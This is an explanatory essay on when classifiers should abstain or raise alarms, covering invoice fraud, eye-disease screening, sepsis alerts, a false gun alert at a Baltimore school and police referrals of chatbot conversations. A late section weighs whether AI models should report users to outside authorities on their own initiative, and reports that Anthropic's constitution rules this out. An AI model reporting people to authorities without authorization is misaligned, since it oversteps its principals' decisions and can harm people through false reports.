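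*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody has, and costs, which companies usually don't know. Inexact probabilities do limited harm, since they matter only when they move an invoice across a threshold. Unknown costs are a bigger problem. If an abstention really costs $50, the threshold should be 10%. A company that keeps it at 4% will abstain on an invoice with a 5% chance of error, spending $50 to avoid an expected loss of $25.

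Chow's rule also treats each invoice separately, so it ignores the way a backlog makes each further abstention more costly.

### The risk-coverage curve

A company that can't estimate what abstaining would cost can still compare the available trade-offs. The usual tool is the risk-coverage curve, which Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) use in *When should we trust the annotation?* for a specialized model that identifies molecules from mass spectra. They sort the model's predictions by confidence and move the threshold across the full range. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, which shows the selective risk at that level of coverage.

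Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, reports such figures for a model that assigns hospital stays to one of 12 care pathways. The test set had 10,000 stays:

| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 65.2% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 61.3% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 35.7% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 13.6% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 7.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 1.4% |

If this model had to answer every time, it would be wrong about two-thirds of the time. With a threshold of 0.95, it is right almost every time, but it answers for only about 90 of the 10,000 stays.

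The curve can mislead a reader applying Chow's rule, because selective risk is an average over all the answers. At a threshold of 0.6, the model gets 13.6% of its answers wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.8 makes the model abstain on about 5% more of all cases, and the table implies that about 18% of its answers to those cases were wrong. If an abstention is 15% as bad as an error, the hospital would do better to abstain on all of them, even though the average error rate at 0.6 is below 15%.

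The shape of the curve depends on how well the confidence score ranks the cases. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive the best possible ranking from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. It ranks each input by

$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)},$$

where $p_c$ describes how common such inputs are among the model's correct answers, and $p_w$ how common they are among its mistakes. No other score gives a lower selective risk at the same coverage. The highest class probability produces the same ranking if the model is calibrated, but modern networks often are not.

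Nobody knows the true ratio, so Heng and Soh estimate it by measuring how close an input is to training examples the model got right and to those it got wrong. A familiar invoice can therefore get a low score if it resembles examples the model got wrong. In their tests on images and text, these scores did better than existing ones when the inputs looked different from the training data but the possible answers stayed the same.

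### Setting a threshold that guarantees an error rate

Suppose the company wants at most 0.05% of its model's answers to be wrong. It could take a day of invoices with known answers that it did not use in training, then pick a threshold that gives 0.05% errors on them. Jürgens and colleagues warn that the error rate on new data may still exceed the target, because the result on any finite sample is partly due to chance. Trying many thresholds makes this worse, since the company is likely to pick one that did well on the sample by chance.

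Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, correct for both problems. They work on language models that answer questions, but their method needs only a score for each answer and a record of whether it was right:

1. Choose $K$ candidate thresholds before looking at the results.
2. For each threshold, count the answers the model would give and the errors among them.
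3. From these counts, calculate an upper limit on the true error rate, using a method that fails with probability at most $\delta/K$.
4. Among the thresholds whose limit is within the target, use the one that answers the most inputs. If there is none, report that the target is unattainable.

Each of the $K$ limits fails with probability at most $\delta/K$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ all of them hold at once, including the one for the chosen threshold.

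The simplest limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If $\hat R$ is the error rate observed among $n$ answers, the limit is

$$\hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The abstaining version in the invoice example made 19 errors in 99,850 answers, or 0.019%. With ten candidate thresholds and $\delta = 0.05$, Hoeffding's limit is about 0.53%, more than ten times the target. The Clopper–Pearson limit, which uses the exact binomial distribution, is about 0.033% and meets the target. The company still could not promise 0.02%, even though the rate it observed was slightly lower.

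Anyone using the method should follow Dong and Shinnou's theorem rather than their pseudocode. The pseudocode tries every score in the test data as a threshold and leaves out the division by $K$, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which here means that future invoices come from the same source as the test invoices. Suppose 1% of the invoices the model answers next month are of a new kind, and the model gets 30% of those wrong. The overall error rate rises to about 0.32%, nearly ten times the guaranteed limit. The threshold stays the same, and the company won't discover the problem until it checks a new sample. A forger who learns what the model accepts can cause such a change on purpose.

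### Can the option to abstain do harm?

Giving a model the option to abstain seems harmless when people don't adapt to its rule, since the model doesn't have to use the option. It might make things worse when people do adapt. For example, job applicants who learn how an automatic filter works may rewrite their CVs to pass it, and letting the filter abstain may change what they write.

Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, prove that the claim holds even then, under certain assumptions. In their model, a decision maker announces a classifier $f$ and an abstention rule $r$. Applicants then decide whether to pay to make themselves look better, which doesn't change how qualified they really are. If $L$ is the decision maker's expected loss and $\bar r^*$ is the best abstention rule, then

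$$L(f, \bar r^*) \le L_{\text{no abstention}}(f).$$

A decision maker with the option to abstain can still announce a rule of never abstaining. Applicants then face the same situation as without the option, so they behave the same way and the loss is the same. The best rule is at least as good as this one, so it can't do worse than a classifier without the option.

The decision maker commits to a rule before applicants respond, so it can credibly rule out abstention. The argument would fail if applicants expected it to abstain in doubtful cases regardless of what it had announced.

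Abstention can do more than avoid losses. In Alkarmi and colleagues' simplest example, each applicant has a true quality between −2 and 2, with every value equally likely, and those above zero are qualified. The penalty an applicant bears for exaggerating grows with the square of the exaggeration, and approval is worth an exaggeration of at most $K = 1$. The decision maker loses 1 for a mistake and $c$ for an abstention.

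Without abstention, the decision maker approves everyone who appears to be at zero or above. All applicants between −1 and 0 then exaggerate to zero and are approved. They make up a quarter of all applicants, so the average loss is 0.25, or $K/4$ for $K$ up to 2.

Now suppose the decision maker abstains on everyone who appears to be between −1 and 1. Unqualified applicants would have to exaggerate by more than 1 to get in, so none do. The qualified applicants between 0 and 1 exaggerate enough to appear to be at 1, and the decision maker approves them. It abstains only on the applicants between −1 and 0, who don't exaggerate, so the average loss is $c/4$, or $cK/4$ in general. If the loss from an abstention is 4% of the loss from an error, as in the invoice example, the average loss falls from 0.25 to 0.01.

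When exaggeration is very easy, the effect can reverse. If $K$ is above 4, anyone can reach any apparent quality. The loss is then 0.5 at every threshold, so abstention doesn't reduce it, but a higher threshold makes people exaggerate more. At the highest threshold, unqualified applicants exaggerate by 3 on average, compared with 1 without abstention.

The theorem assumes that the decision maker uses the best abstention rule, knows how much loss an abstention causes, and bears that loss itself. These assumptions may fail in practice, and the last is already questionable in the example. Abstention forces the qualified applicants between 0 and 1, who would otherwise be approved as they are, to exaggerate. This reduces their benefit from approval by a third on average, and the decision maker's loss does not include that reduction.

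### When confidence picks the wrong cases

A threshold on a confidence score may be far from the best abstention rule. Doku proves that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if and only if the answers in any band of confidence are, on average, no more accurate than the answers above that band. This is because dropping a group of answers lowers the average only if that group was more accurate than the answers that remain.

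Doku's experiments show how the condition can fail. One model predicted film ratings, with a confidence score based on the number of earlier ratings for the user or the film. The score worked when the test users were new, and abstaining on the least certain quarter of predictions cut the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points.

The result was different when the test ratings came from a later period than the training data. The typical error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 when the model abstained on 10% of predictions, but rose to 1.035 at 25%, which is worse than answering everything. The score measured how much data the model had, but these errors came from changes in taste after the training period.

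An invoice company could make the same mistake by trusting its model more when a supplier has a long history. This makes sense when the main danger is an unknown supplier, but a long history is a poor guide if criminals have taken over the email account of a supplier the company has paid for ten years.

A better uncertainty score can help. Doku also trained five versions of the film model and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. With this measure, abstaining on a quarter of predictions cut the error on the later ratings from 1.024 to 1.001. Features that describe how recent the data are also helped, but neither method removed the problem completely.

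In another test, on advertising data, the confidence score failed simply because it was badly built. Its weights were chosen by hand, and 9.31% of low-confidence sessions led to a purchase or similar action, compared with 6.92% of medium-confidence ones. A simple statistical model trained on the same features put the groups in the right order. A company can find such faults by grouping test cases by confidence and checking each group's accuracy, provided the cases are recent enough to reflect any change.

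Attackers make the problem harder because they can choose inputs on which the model has no good basis for an answer. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, study a stream of $T$ inputs, most from an ordinary source and the rest from an adversary. The model answers or abstains on each input, then receives the right answer but never the input's source. Every wrong answer counts as an error, while an abstention counts as one only if the input was ordinary.

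The number of errors a model makes depends on whether it has access to the distribution of ordinary inputs. If it does, an earlier method keeps the expected number of errors over $T$ inputs to the order of $d^2 \log T$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. Edelman and Goel prove that without this access the number can grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, even for a simple family of rules with $d = 1$. For a million inputs, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 and the natural logarithm of $T$ is about 14, though both bounds leave out constant factors.

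In the proof, the adversary divides the stream into about $\sqrt{T}$ blocks, each with its own kind of input. Only one block comes from the ordinary source, and the model can't identify which. Each abstention has about a 1 in $\sqrt{T}$ chance of being on an ordinary input, which would count as an error. Answering carries a risk of error of the same order. Over $T$ inputs, either choice leads to about $\sqrt{T}$ errors.

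A trustworthy record of ordinary invoices is therefore very valuable to a company under attack. Some of the model's other assumptions are optimistic, however. A company often learns about a fraud months later, if at all. The model also assigns no cost to abstaining on the adversary's inputs, whereas at $20 per abstention, a thousand fake invoices would cost the company $20,000.

### Who bears the cost: screening for eye disease

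Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina and can cause blindness if doctors don't find it early. Around 2020, Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, and patients could wait up to ten weeks for one to read a photograph of their eyes. Google built a model that could read the photographs in minutes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied its use in 11 Thai clinics.

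Google's system for reading eye photographs rejected those of poor quality to keep its results accurate. It rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients without a result had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who couldn't easily take time off work or had no car. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs.

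Chow's rule shows how this can happen even if the designers choose their threshold carefully. Suppose a wrong result costs $500, rebooking a patient costs the clinic $2, and the extra trip costs the patient $30. If the designers count only the clinic's cost, the system should reject any photograph with more than a 0.4% chance of error. If they count the trip as well, the limit is 6.4%. A system that uses the lower limit rejects every photograph between the two, even though answering would be cheaper overall.

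More recent deployments have had similar rates. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, examined a Google system called ARDA after it had screened more than 600,000 patients. In a sample of 4,537 patients, ARDA couldn't grade the photographs of 20.9%, while ophthalmologists found only 13.1% ungradable. If the sample is typical, about 125,000 patients got no grade. The clinics referred these patients. Brant and colleagues write that such cases impose significant costs on patients and health systems, and that each institution could in principle adjust the threshold.

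The caution had a benefit, because ARDA detected 97% of severe cases among the photographs it did grade. It graded the other four patients as having moderate disease, so the clinics still referred them.

A German study allows a more direct test of whether abstention is worth it. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, ran two systems on photographs from the same 1,716 patients at a diabetes centre. IDx-DR gave no result for 438 patients because of image quality. RetCAD scored every photograph, though it also marked those of 120 patients as poor and suggested a referral, which combines an answer with an alarm. The table shows what would have happened if the centre had sent every patient with a positive result or no result to an ophthalmologist:

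| System | Patients referred | Severe cases missed | Moderate or severe cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 900 | 2 | 18 |
| RetCAD, standard threshold | 369 | 13 | 80 |
| RetCAD, lower threshold | 766 | 2 | 15 |

With standard settings, the system that abstained was much safer, but it required 531 more examinations. When Poschkamp and colleagues lowered RetCAD's threshold for referral, it didn't miss more of the severe cases than IDx-DR did, and it referred 134 fewer patients. They chose the lower threshold using the same patients they tested it on, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic.

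A new threshold could replace abstention here because patients without a result go to the ophthalmologist, just as patients with a positive result do. In general, when abstaining leads to the same action as one of the answers, it has the same effect as giving that answer more often. Abstention adds more when it leads to something different, such as a second photograph.

Published accuracy figures often leave out these costs. IDx-DR detected 90.2% of moderate or severe cases among the patients it could assess. Counting patients without a result as missed lowers the figure to 52.7%. That figure is too low for a clinic that refers every patient without a result, but realistic for patients who never make the second trip. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a 2025 review, reports that studies lack data on ungradable images, and cites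 an earlier review in which nearly 31 studies had excluded such images from their results.

Systems can also abstain too rarely. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a 2025 study from India, human graders found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, but the AI declined to grade only four eyes. It graded all 21 of the ungradable eyes that had cataracts, which cloud the lens.

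### Unequal effects on groups

A threshold can affect some groups more than others even when the operator doesn't intend to discriminate. In Brant and colleagues' sample, ARDA couldn't grade 32.5% of patients over 60, compared with 14.9% of younger patients. Cataracts are more common in old age and may explain part of the gap. If so, some older patients may have benefited from seeing an ophthalmologist, but older patients as a group also had to make more of the extra trips.

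Abstention can also change how accurate the remaining answers are for each group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five image and text datasets in which a misleading clue works for most cases but fails for a minority. For example, many chest X-rays of patients with fluid around the lung show a chest tube, the usual treatment. A model can learn to look for the tube and then miss patients without one, who may be those nobody has treated yet.

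As the models abstained more, their average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy for the worst-performing group rose less or even fell. When models judging whether one sentence follows from another abstained on half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. In a task that involved identifying hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell.

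Abstaining can lower a model's accuracy on the cases it still answers when a misleading clue makes it confident as well as wrong. For example, among 100 patients with such a clue, a model might be wrong about 60 and unsure about only 10 of those. It might be right about the other 40 and unsure about 20 of them. If it abstains whenever it is unsure, it gives 20 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so its accuracy falls from 40% to 29%.

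Jones and colleagues tested whether the models treated the groups evenly by comparing them with a hypothetical model that gives the same number of right and wrong answers but abstains without regard to group. The real models did substantially worse than the hypothetical one on the group with the lowest accuracy. Training models for similar accuracy in every group before adding abstention helped, and abstention then improved accuracy for all the groups. This training requires knowing which group each training example belongs to, and a company may not have that information or may not be allowed to use it.

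Later work has found the same danger in some cases but not others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can amplify existing disparities when a model's uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. When set to abstain on 20% of cases overall, the models abstained on 19–22% for each gender. They abstained more often for older students, on 22–29% of cases in Years 9 to 11 compared with 15–18% in Years 5 to 8. The paper attributes this difference to harder mathematics and does not consider it unfair.

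Models that abstain equally often for all students could still be unfair, because their answers could be less accurate for some of them. Unequal rates may be fair if the cases the models abstain on really are harder and the fallback handles them well.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes dropping confidence thresholds because they have a disparate impact on small subgroups. For a yes-or-no decision, its method abstains on a subgroup only if the data contain enough evidence to reject both "always yes" and "always no" for that subgroup. The model therefore doesn't abstain on a subgroup merely because it is small. The likely drawback is that a small subgroup rarely provides enough evidence to reject either rule, so the model will keep answering based on little evidence.

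## Alarms: what they claim, who receives them and how many are false

An alarm is a claim that something is wrong, so it can be false, and a false alarm can hurt the person it concerns. If a model reports an honest invoice to the fraud team, the supplier may wait weeks for the money, and the report may stay on file and make the next invoice look more suspicious. An abstention isn't a claim about the supplier, since the model may have abstained only because the scan was blurred.

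An abstention always triggers some fallback, but an alarm has no effect if nobody reads it. The designer therefore has to choose a recipient with the authority to act on the alarm, and must also provide a way to withdraw it.

### Nine true alarms and a thousand false ones

Suppose the invoice company, with its ten frauds among 100,000 invoices a day, installs an alarm that detects 90% of frauds and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it goes off for 1% of honest invoices. It catches nine of the ten frauds, but it also goes off for about 1,000 of the 99,990 honest invoices. The fraud team receives roughly 1,009 alarms a day, and fewer than one in a hundred is correct. At five minutes each, checking them would take 84 hours of work a day.

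Alarm precision is the share of alarms that are correct. If $\pi$ is the base rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.9}{0.0001 \times 0.9 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.9\%.$$

For half the alarms to be correct, there can be only nine false alarms a day. That requires a false-alarm rate of 9/99,990, or about 0.009%, which is 111 times lower than 1%. Catching more frauds would barely help. If the system caught all ten but kept the 1% false-alarm rate, only 1.0% of its alarms would be correct.

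Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). His example is a network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intruders. Even a detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000 produces ten false alarms a day, so a third of its alarms are wrong. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate, more than the detection rate, limits what such a system can do.

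Tests often overstate an alarm's precision, because developers include far more frauds than occur in practice in order to have enough to measure detection. If half the invoices in a test set are fraudulent, the same alarm has a precision of 98.9%. A buyer who expects that figure to hold in the company's own pipeline will overestimate the alarm's precision by a factor of about 110.

An alarm with low precision can still be useful. An invoice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being fraudulent before the alarm and about a 1 in 112 chance after it. If a fraud costs €2,155, the European average for a fraudulent credit transfer, checking an alarm saves about €19 on average. That easily justifies a €1 automated lookup of the supplier's bank account, but not an hour of an investigator's time. It would also be unreasonable to accuse the supplier of anything at these odds.

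A second check can raise precision considerably. Suppose it also catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest invoices, and the company raises an alarm only when both checks flag an invoice. If their errors are independent, about eight frauds and ten honest invoices remain, so 45% of the alarms are correct. Independent errors are hard to get in practice, because two models trained on the same invoices will probably wrongly flag the same odd layouts, and then the second adds little.

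### Alarm overload in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose medical-record software runs in many American hospitals, sells a model that scores each patient's sepsis risk every few minutes and can alert staff when the score is high.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. At a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model would have raised alerts for 6,971 stays (18%). Only 12% of those patients had sepsis, and the model missed 67% of all patients with sepsis.

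Unlike in the invoice example, precision was low here mainly because the model was inaccurate. Sepsis was 700 times as common among these patients as fraud is among the invoices, so a model with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would have been correct in 87% of its sepsis alerts. The Epic model caught 33% of cases and raised false alarms for 17% of the other patients. A hospital could not have fixed this by moving the threshold, since a higher one would have missed even more cases.

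The alerts may also come too late to give the recipient new information. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Fahad Kamran and colleagues examined about 77,000 hospital stays at the same university. The model's AUROC was 0.62 when they counted every score from before a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. It fell to nearly 0.5, no better than chance, when they left out scores from after clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis. The model was probably picking up doctors' suspicions from their orders, which are among its inputs.

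The Epic alerts did better in a trial by Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022), which randomly assigned 598 emergency patients in Cleveland to care with or without them. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as to doctors and nurses. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 without. Someone in the emergency department was ready to act on each alert, and the pharmacist could prepare the drug. The trial is small and covers one hospital, but it shows that even a weak alarm can help when it reaches people who can act on it. Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data, so none of these figures describes the current version.

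The number of alerts can itself be informative. In another study, from 2021, Wong and colleagues counted sepsis alerts at 24 American hospitals as COVID-19 arrived. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients, but the daily number of alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. These counts were enough to show, without checking individual alerts, that either the patients or the model's fit to them had changed.

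### Alarms about the stream

A jump like that is a reason to raise an alarm about the whole stream of inputs. An alarm about one input goes to someone who can examine that case, but an alarm about the stream goes to whoever maintains the model and doesn't place any particular person under suspicion. The stream alarm also largely avoids the base-rate problem, because it uses thousands of inputs to make only one decision a day.

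A simple way to build one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control in factories. It adds up small excesses over time, so that a modest but lasting change eventually stands out. In its upward form,

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k),$$

where $x_t$ is today's measurement and $k$ is a reference value a little above normal. The sum falls on ordinary days but never below zero. When it exceeds a limit $h$, the alarm goes off.

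Suppose the invoice model normally abstains on 150 invoices a day, with a standard deviation of about 12. The company sets $k = 156$ and $h = 60$. On day 4, a new kind of invoice starts arriving and raises the average to about 165.

| Day | Abstentions | Difference from 156 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | −8 | 0 |
| 2 | 161 | +5 | 5 |
| 3 | 139 | −17 | 0 |
| 4 | 168 | +12 | 12 |
| 5 | 163 | +7 | 19 |
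| 6 | 172 | +16 | 35 |
| 7 | 159 | +3 | 38 |
| 8 | 170 | +14 | 52 |
| 9 | 166 | +10 | 62 |

The alarm goes off on day 9, the sixth day of the change, although no single day's count stands out. A rule that triggered only on days with more than 187 abstentions, three standard deviations above normal, would have taken more than three weeks on average to detect the change. If the daily counts are independent and vary only by chance, both rules give a false alarm about once in two years, so the faster detection doesn't bring more false alarms. But real invoices arrive in monthly and seasonal waves, which the company would have to correct for first.

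This alarm tracks the model's uncertainty, but a model can stop working without becoming more uncertain. Ursina Sanderink tests that possibility in *When Alpha Breaks* (2026), using a model that ranks up to 100 American companies linked to AI by how well their shares should do over the next 20 trading days. From 2016 to 2023, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.072 with the shares' actual performance, which is small but can be profitable. From 2024, when investors' enthusiasm shifted among AI companies, the correlation fell to 0.010.

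Sanderink trained a second model to predict how far each stock's predicted rank would be from its actual rank. Stocks with higher predicted errors did tend to have larger actual errors, but combining the estimates across all the stocks did not reliably show when the whole ranking had stopped working. The VIX, a common index of expected market turbulence, was slightly worse than chance at predicting whether the ranking would work, with an AUROC of 0.449.

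Checking the model's recent accuracy did work, within limits. A score based on past results had an AUROC of 0.72 overall and 0.75 from 2024 onward. At Sanderink's chosen threshold, the strategy stayed out of the market on 47% of dates, and the ranking worked on 80% of the dates when it did trade. The evidence covers one small group of stocks and one main breakdown, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But the second model failed for a general reason. It learned from past errors which stocks were hard to rank, and a change in the market can cause errors on the easy ones too.

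An invoice company could likewise apply a CUSUM to its confirmed errors as well as its abstentions, but the errors would take longer to confirm. A stock-picking model's results are known after 20 trading days, while a fraud may take months to surface. Checking approved invoices at random is faster but finds very little. If 99,900 invoices are approved each day and four of them are fraudulent, a team that thoroughly checks 200 a day will find one fraud about every four months.

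### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

Alarms about individuals can do harm even when reviewers catch the mistake. On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was eating Doritos outside the school when an AI system connected to its cameras reported a possible gun, and armed police came.

The system, made by the company Omnilert, is a specialized model in an automated pipeline. It searches camera images for objects that look like firearms. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Omnilert's monitoring staff review detections above a set threshold and forward some to the school district, where trained staff either cancel the alert or validate it and call the police. Other administrators receive the same notifications, but only for awareness, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community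 Update* (2025).

The alert arrived at 7:04 that evening. By 7:06 the district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager and a safe-schools facilitator from the police department had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the school's principal, who had seen the alert but not the cancellation, reported it to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, that officer called the local precinct. The first police officer arrived at 7:23 in response to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon", according to Baltimore County Public Schools.

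The claim became stronger as it was passed along. The software had found an object that might be a gun, and three reviewers had decided that it was not one, but the police heard that there was a person with a weapon. The police had the most power to do harm, and they did not know that the original alert was uncertain or that the reviewers had rejected it.

The Baltimore Banner gives a detailed account of a November 2025 report on the incident by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education. The investigators found that the system had reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers, and not to the crisp packet alone. An Omnilert spokesperson had blamed problems with the image, including the way the packet was lit. According to Matthews, the inspector general also listed the object's reflective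 properties as a cause.

The principal had opened a link in a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. The investigators concluded that anyone doing this on a phone could easily overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal said the cancellation was discovered only after the police had cleared the school grounds. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The district told investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but it produced no attendance records, so the inspector general could not confirm this.

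The district accepted the inspector general's recommendations to review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train senior staff and police together twice a year. These address the right fault, but a technical change would probably be more dependable than training. If cancelling an alert replaced the image behind every link with the word "cancelled", a recipient could not act on an old alert by mistake.

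The investigators found no bias in the software, since it looks for moving objects and does not take race or gender into account. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that racial bias played a part. Davis questioned whether the principal would have called for help if the students had been white. A system that doesn't use race as an input can still make more mistakes about some groups than others, as the chest X-ray models did with patients who had no chest tube. Ruling this out would require comparing false-alarm rates between groups.

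In November 2026, Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers. They allege that officers arrived with guns drawn, ordered them to their knees, and handcuffed and searched them. They also allege that the schools used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", as Griffith reports in *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (2026). Omnilert has previously said that its system worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and forwarding it for human review.

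The students also allege that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false. Matthews points out that the inspector general's findings were narrower. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district over two years required a call to the police. The other alerts were not all errors, since some involved replica guns or other objects that deserved a look. If both figures describe the same detections, fewer than one in 2,500 of the objects that the software flagged required a call to the police.

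The students also claim that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. If alerts with such scores commonly reach the district, and fewer than 1% of alerts need the police, the 90% figure must be miscalibrated. A principal who saw it beside a blurred image would have good reason to be frightened and no way of knowing that it greatly overstated the risk.

Police found no threat in another false alarm in the district, when Parkville High School moved students after a report of a possible gun, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025). Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but can also cause a system to miss real guns. In Nashville, a student injured in a fatal school shooting in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system failed to detect the gunman's pistol. The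 court has not ruled on that claim.

### Should alarms go to outside authorities?

At Kenwood, the operator's staff had decided not to involve the police. Developers could also design a model to send some alarms directly to the police or a regulator, without staff deciding first.

The main reason to send alarms to someone other than the operator is that the operator may be the wrongdoer. If a manager pays a bribe through a consultant's invoice, an alarm sent to that manager only warns them that the payment was flagged. Operators may also ignore alarms that are expensive to act on, especially when the harm is to other people.

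Sometimes the person in danger is someone the operator doesn't know. In November 2026, Israeli authorities charged a man in the northern town of Katzrin with making threats after police learned of an AI chatbot conversation in which he allegedly threatened to kill his wife. She told police that he had also threatened her directly, and officers seized his legally owned gun, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli man indicted after asking AI chatbot how to kill wife*. The authorities have not yet proved anything in court, but if police had not learned of the conversation, they might not have spoken to her in time.

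The strongest counterargument is the base rate. If a thousand companies used the invoice alarm and it reported directly to the police, the police would receive about a million false reports a day and 9,000 true ones. The police would soon stop reading the reports. Severe cases are usually rarer than invoice fraud, so an even larger share of the reports would be false, and each false report would do more harm.

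Narrow models also lack the information that would clear a suspect, such as a supplier's explanation. A competitor could trigger reports by submitting forged invoices in the supplier's name.

Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, warns that police may treat an AI system's output as a substitute for evidence. In one American court case, an immigration officer testified that a raid had relied on a lead from software, but did not know what data the lead was based on. In at least three cases reported over the past year, people spent months in jail after mistaken facial-recognition matches. Laperruque also describes police hiding the role of such software from courts and defendants, which makes errors hard to contest. The authorities chose to use these tools, so police might treat a report from a company's model differently, but the examples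 make it unsafe to assume that police would catch the model's mistakes.

The AI company Anthropic weighed similar arguments in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should behave and which the company uses to train them. Anthropic accepts that a model could, in principle, be justified in reporting severe human misconduct to outsiders without permission after exhausting other options. But it does not think Claude's judgement is good enough yet, and it says that mistakes could do serious harm and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports. For now, it wants Claude to "basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing as an option".

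Claude may still raise concerns in the conversation, decline to take part, or report through a channel that an authorized person has opened to it. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some of its specialized models do not fully fit it. The reasons seem to apply even more strongly to a narrow model, which usually has less context and cannot ask questions.

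### Who reported the Claude users to the police?

In the second half of 2026, police in several places acted on conversations with Claude. Some headlines credited the model, including the one on Khan's *Is Steven Spielberg's 'Minority Report' Becoming Reality?* (2026), which described Claude as flagging violent threats before they happen. The available evidence suggests that Anthropic, not Claude, contacted the police. Claude's constitution would not have allowed it to do so on its own initiative.

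The clearest case is in Florida, where a woman allegedly told Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the arrest report. According to investigators, Anthropic's platform monitors conversations for key phrases and potentially threatening content. Because the statements were severe, they went to a human review team, which reported them to law enforcement. So monitoring separate from Claude raised the alarm, and company staff made the referral. Deputies arrested the woman, and court records list a felony charge. The sheriff said that she described using AI like a diary.

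In an earlier case, a user told Claude on a Friday in August that he had bought a rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that the company notified the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning and banned the account. The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and by early September police had neither arrested nor charged him.

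In the most recent case, South Korean police on 2 December searched the home of a man in his forties who had allegedly threatened, in a conversation with Claude, to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. They acted on information from the FBI, according to New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). Anthropic had reportedly alerted the FBI, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026). Police found no explosives. IBTimes UK reported that police were considering charges, but a day later *韩国男子威胁炸AI公司遭上门搜查* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 齐鲁晚报, described the case as closed.

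| Case | What first flagged the conversation | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, August | Not established | Anthropic, to the local police |
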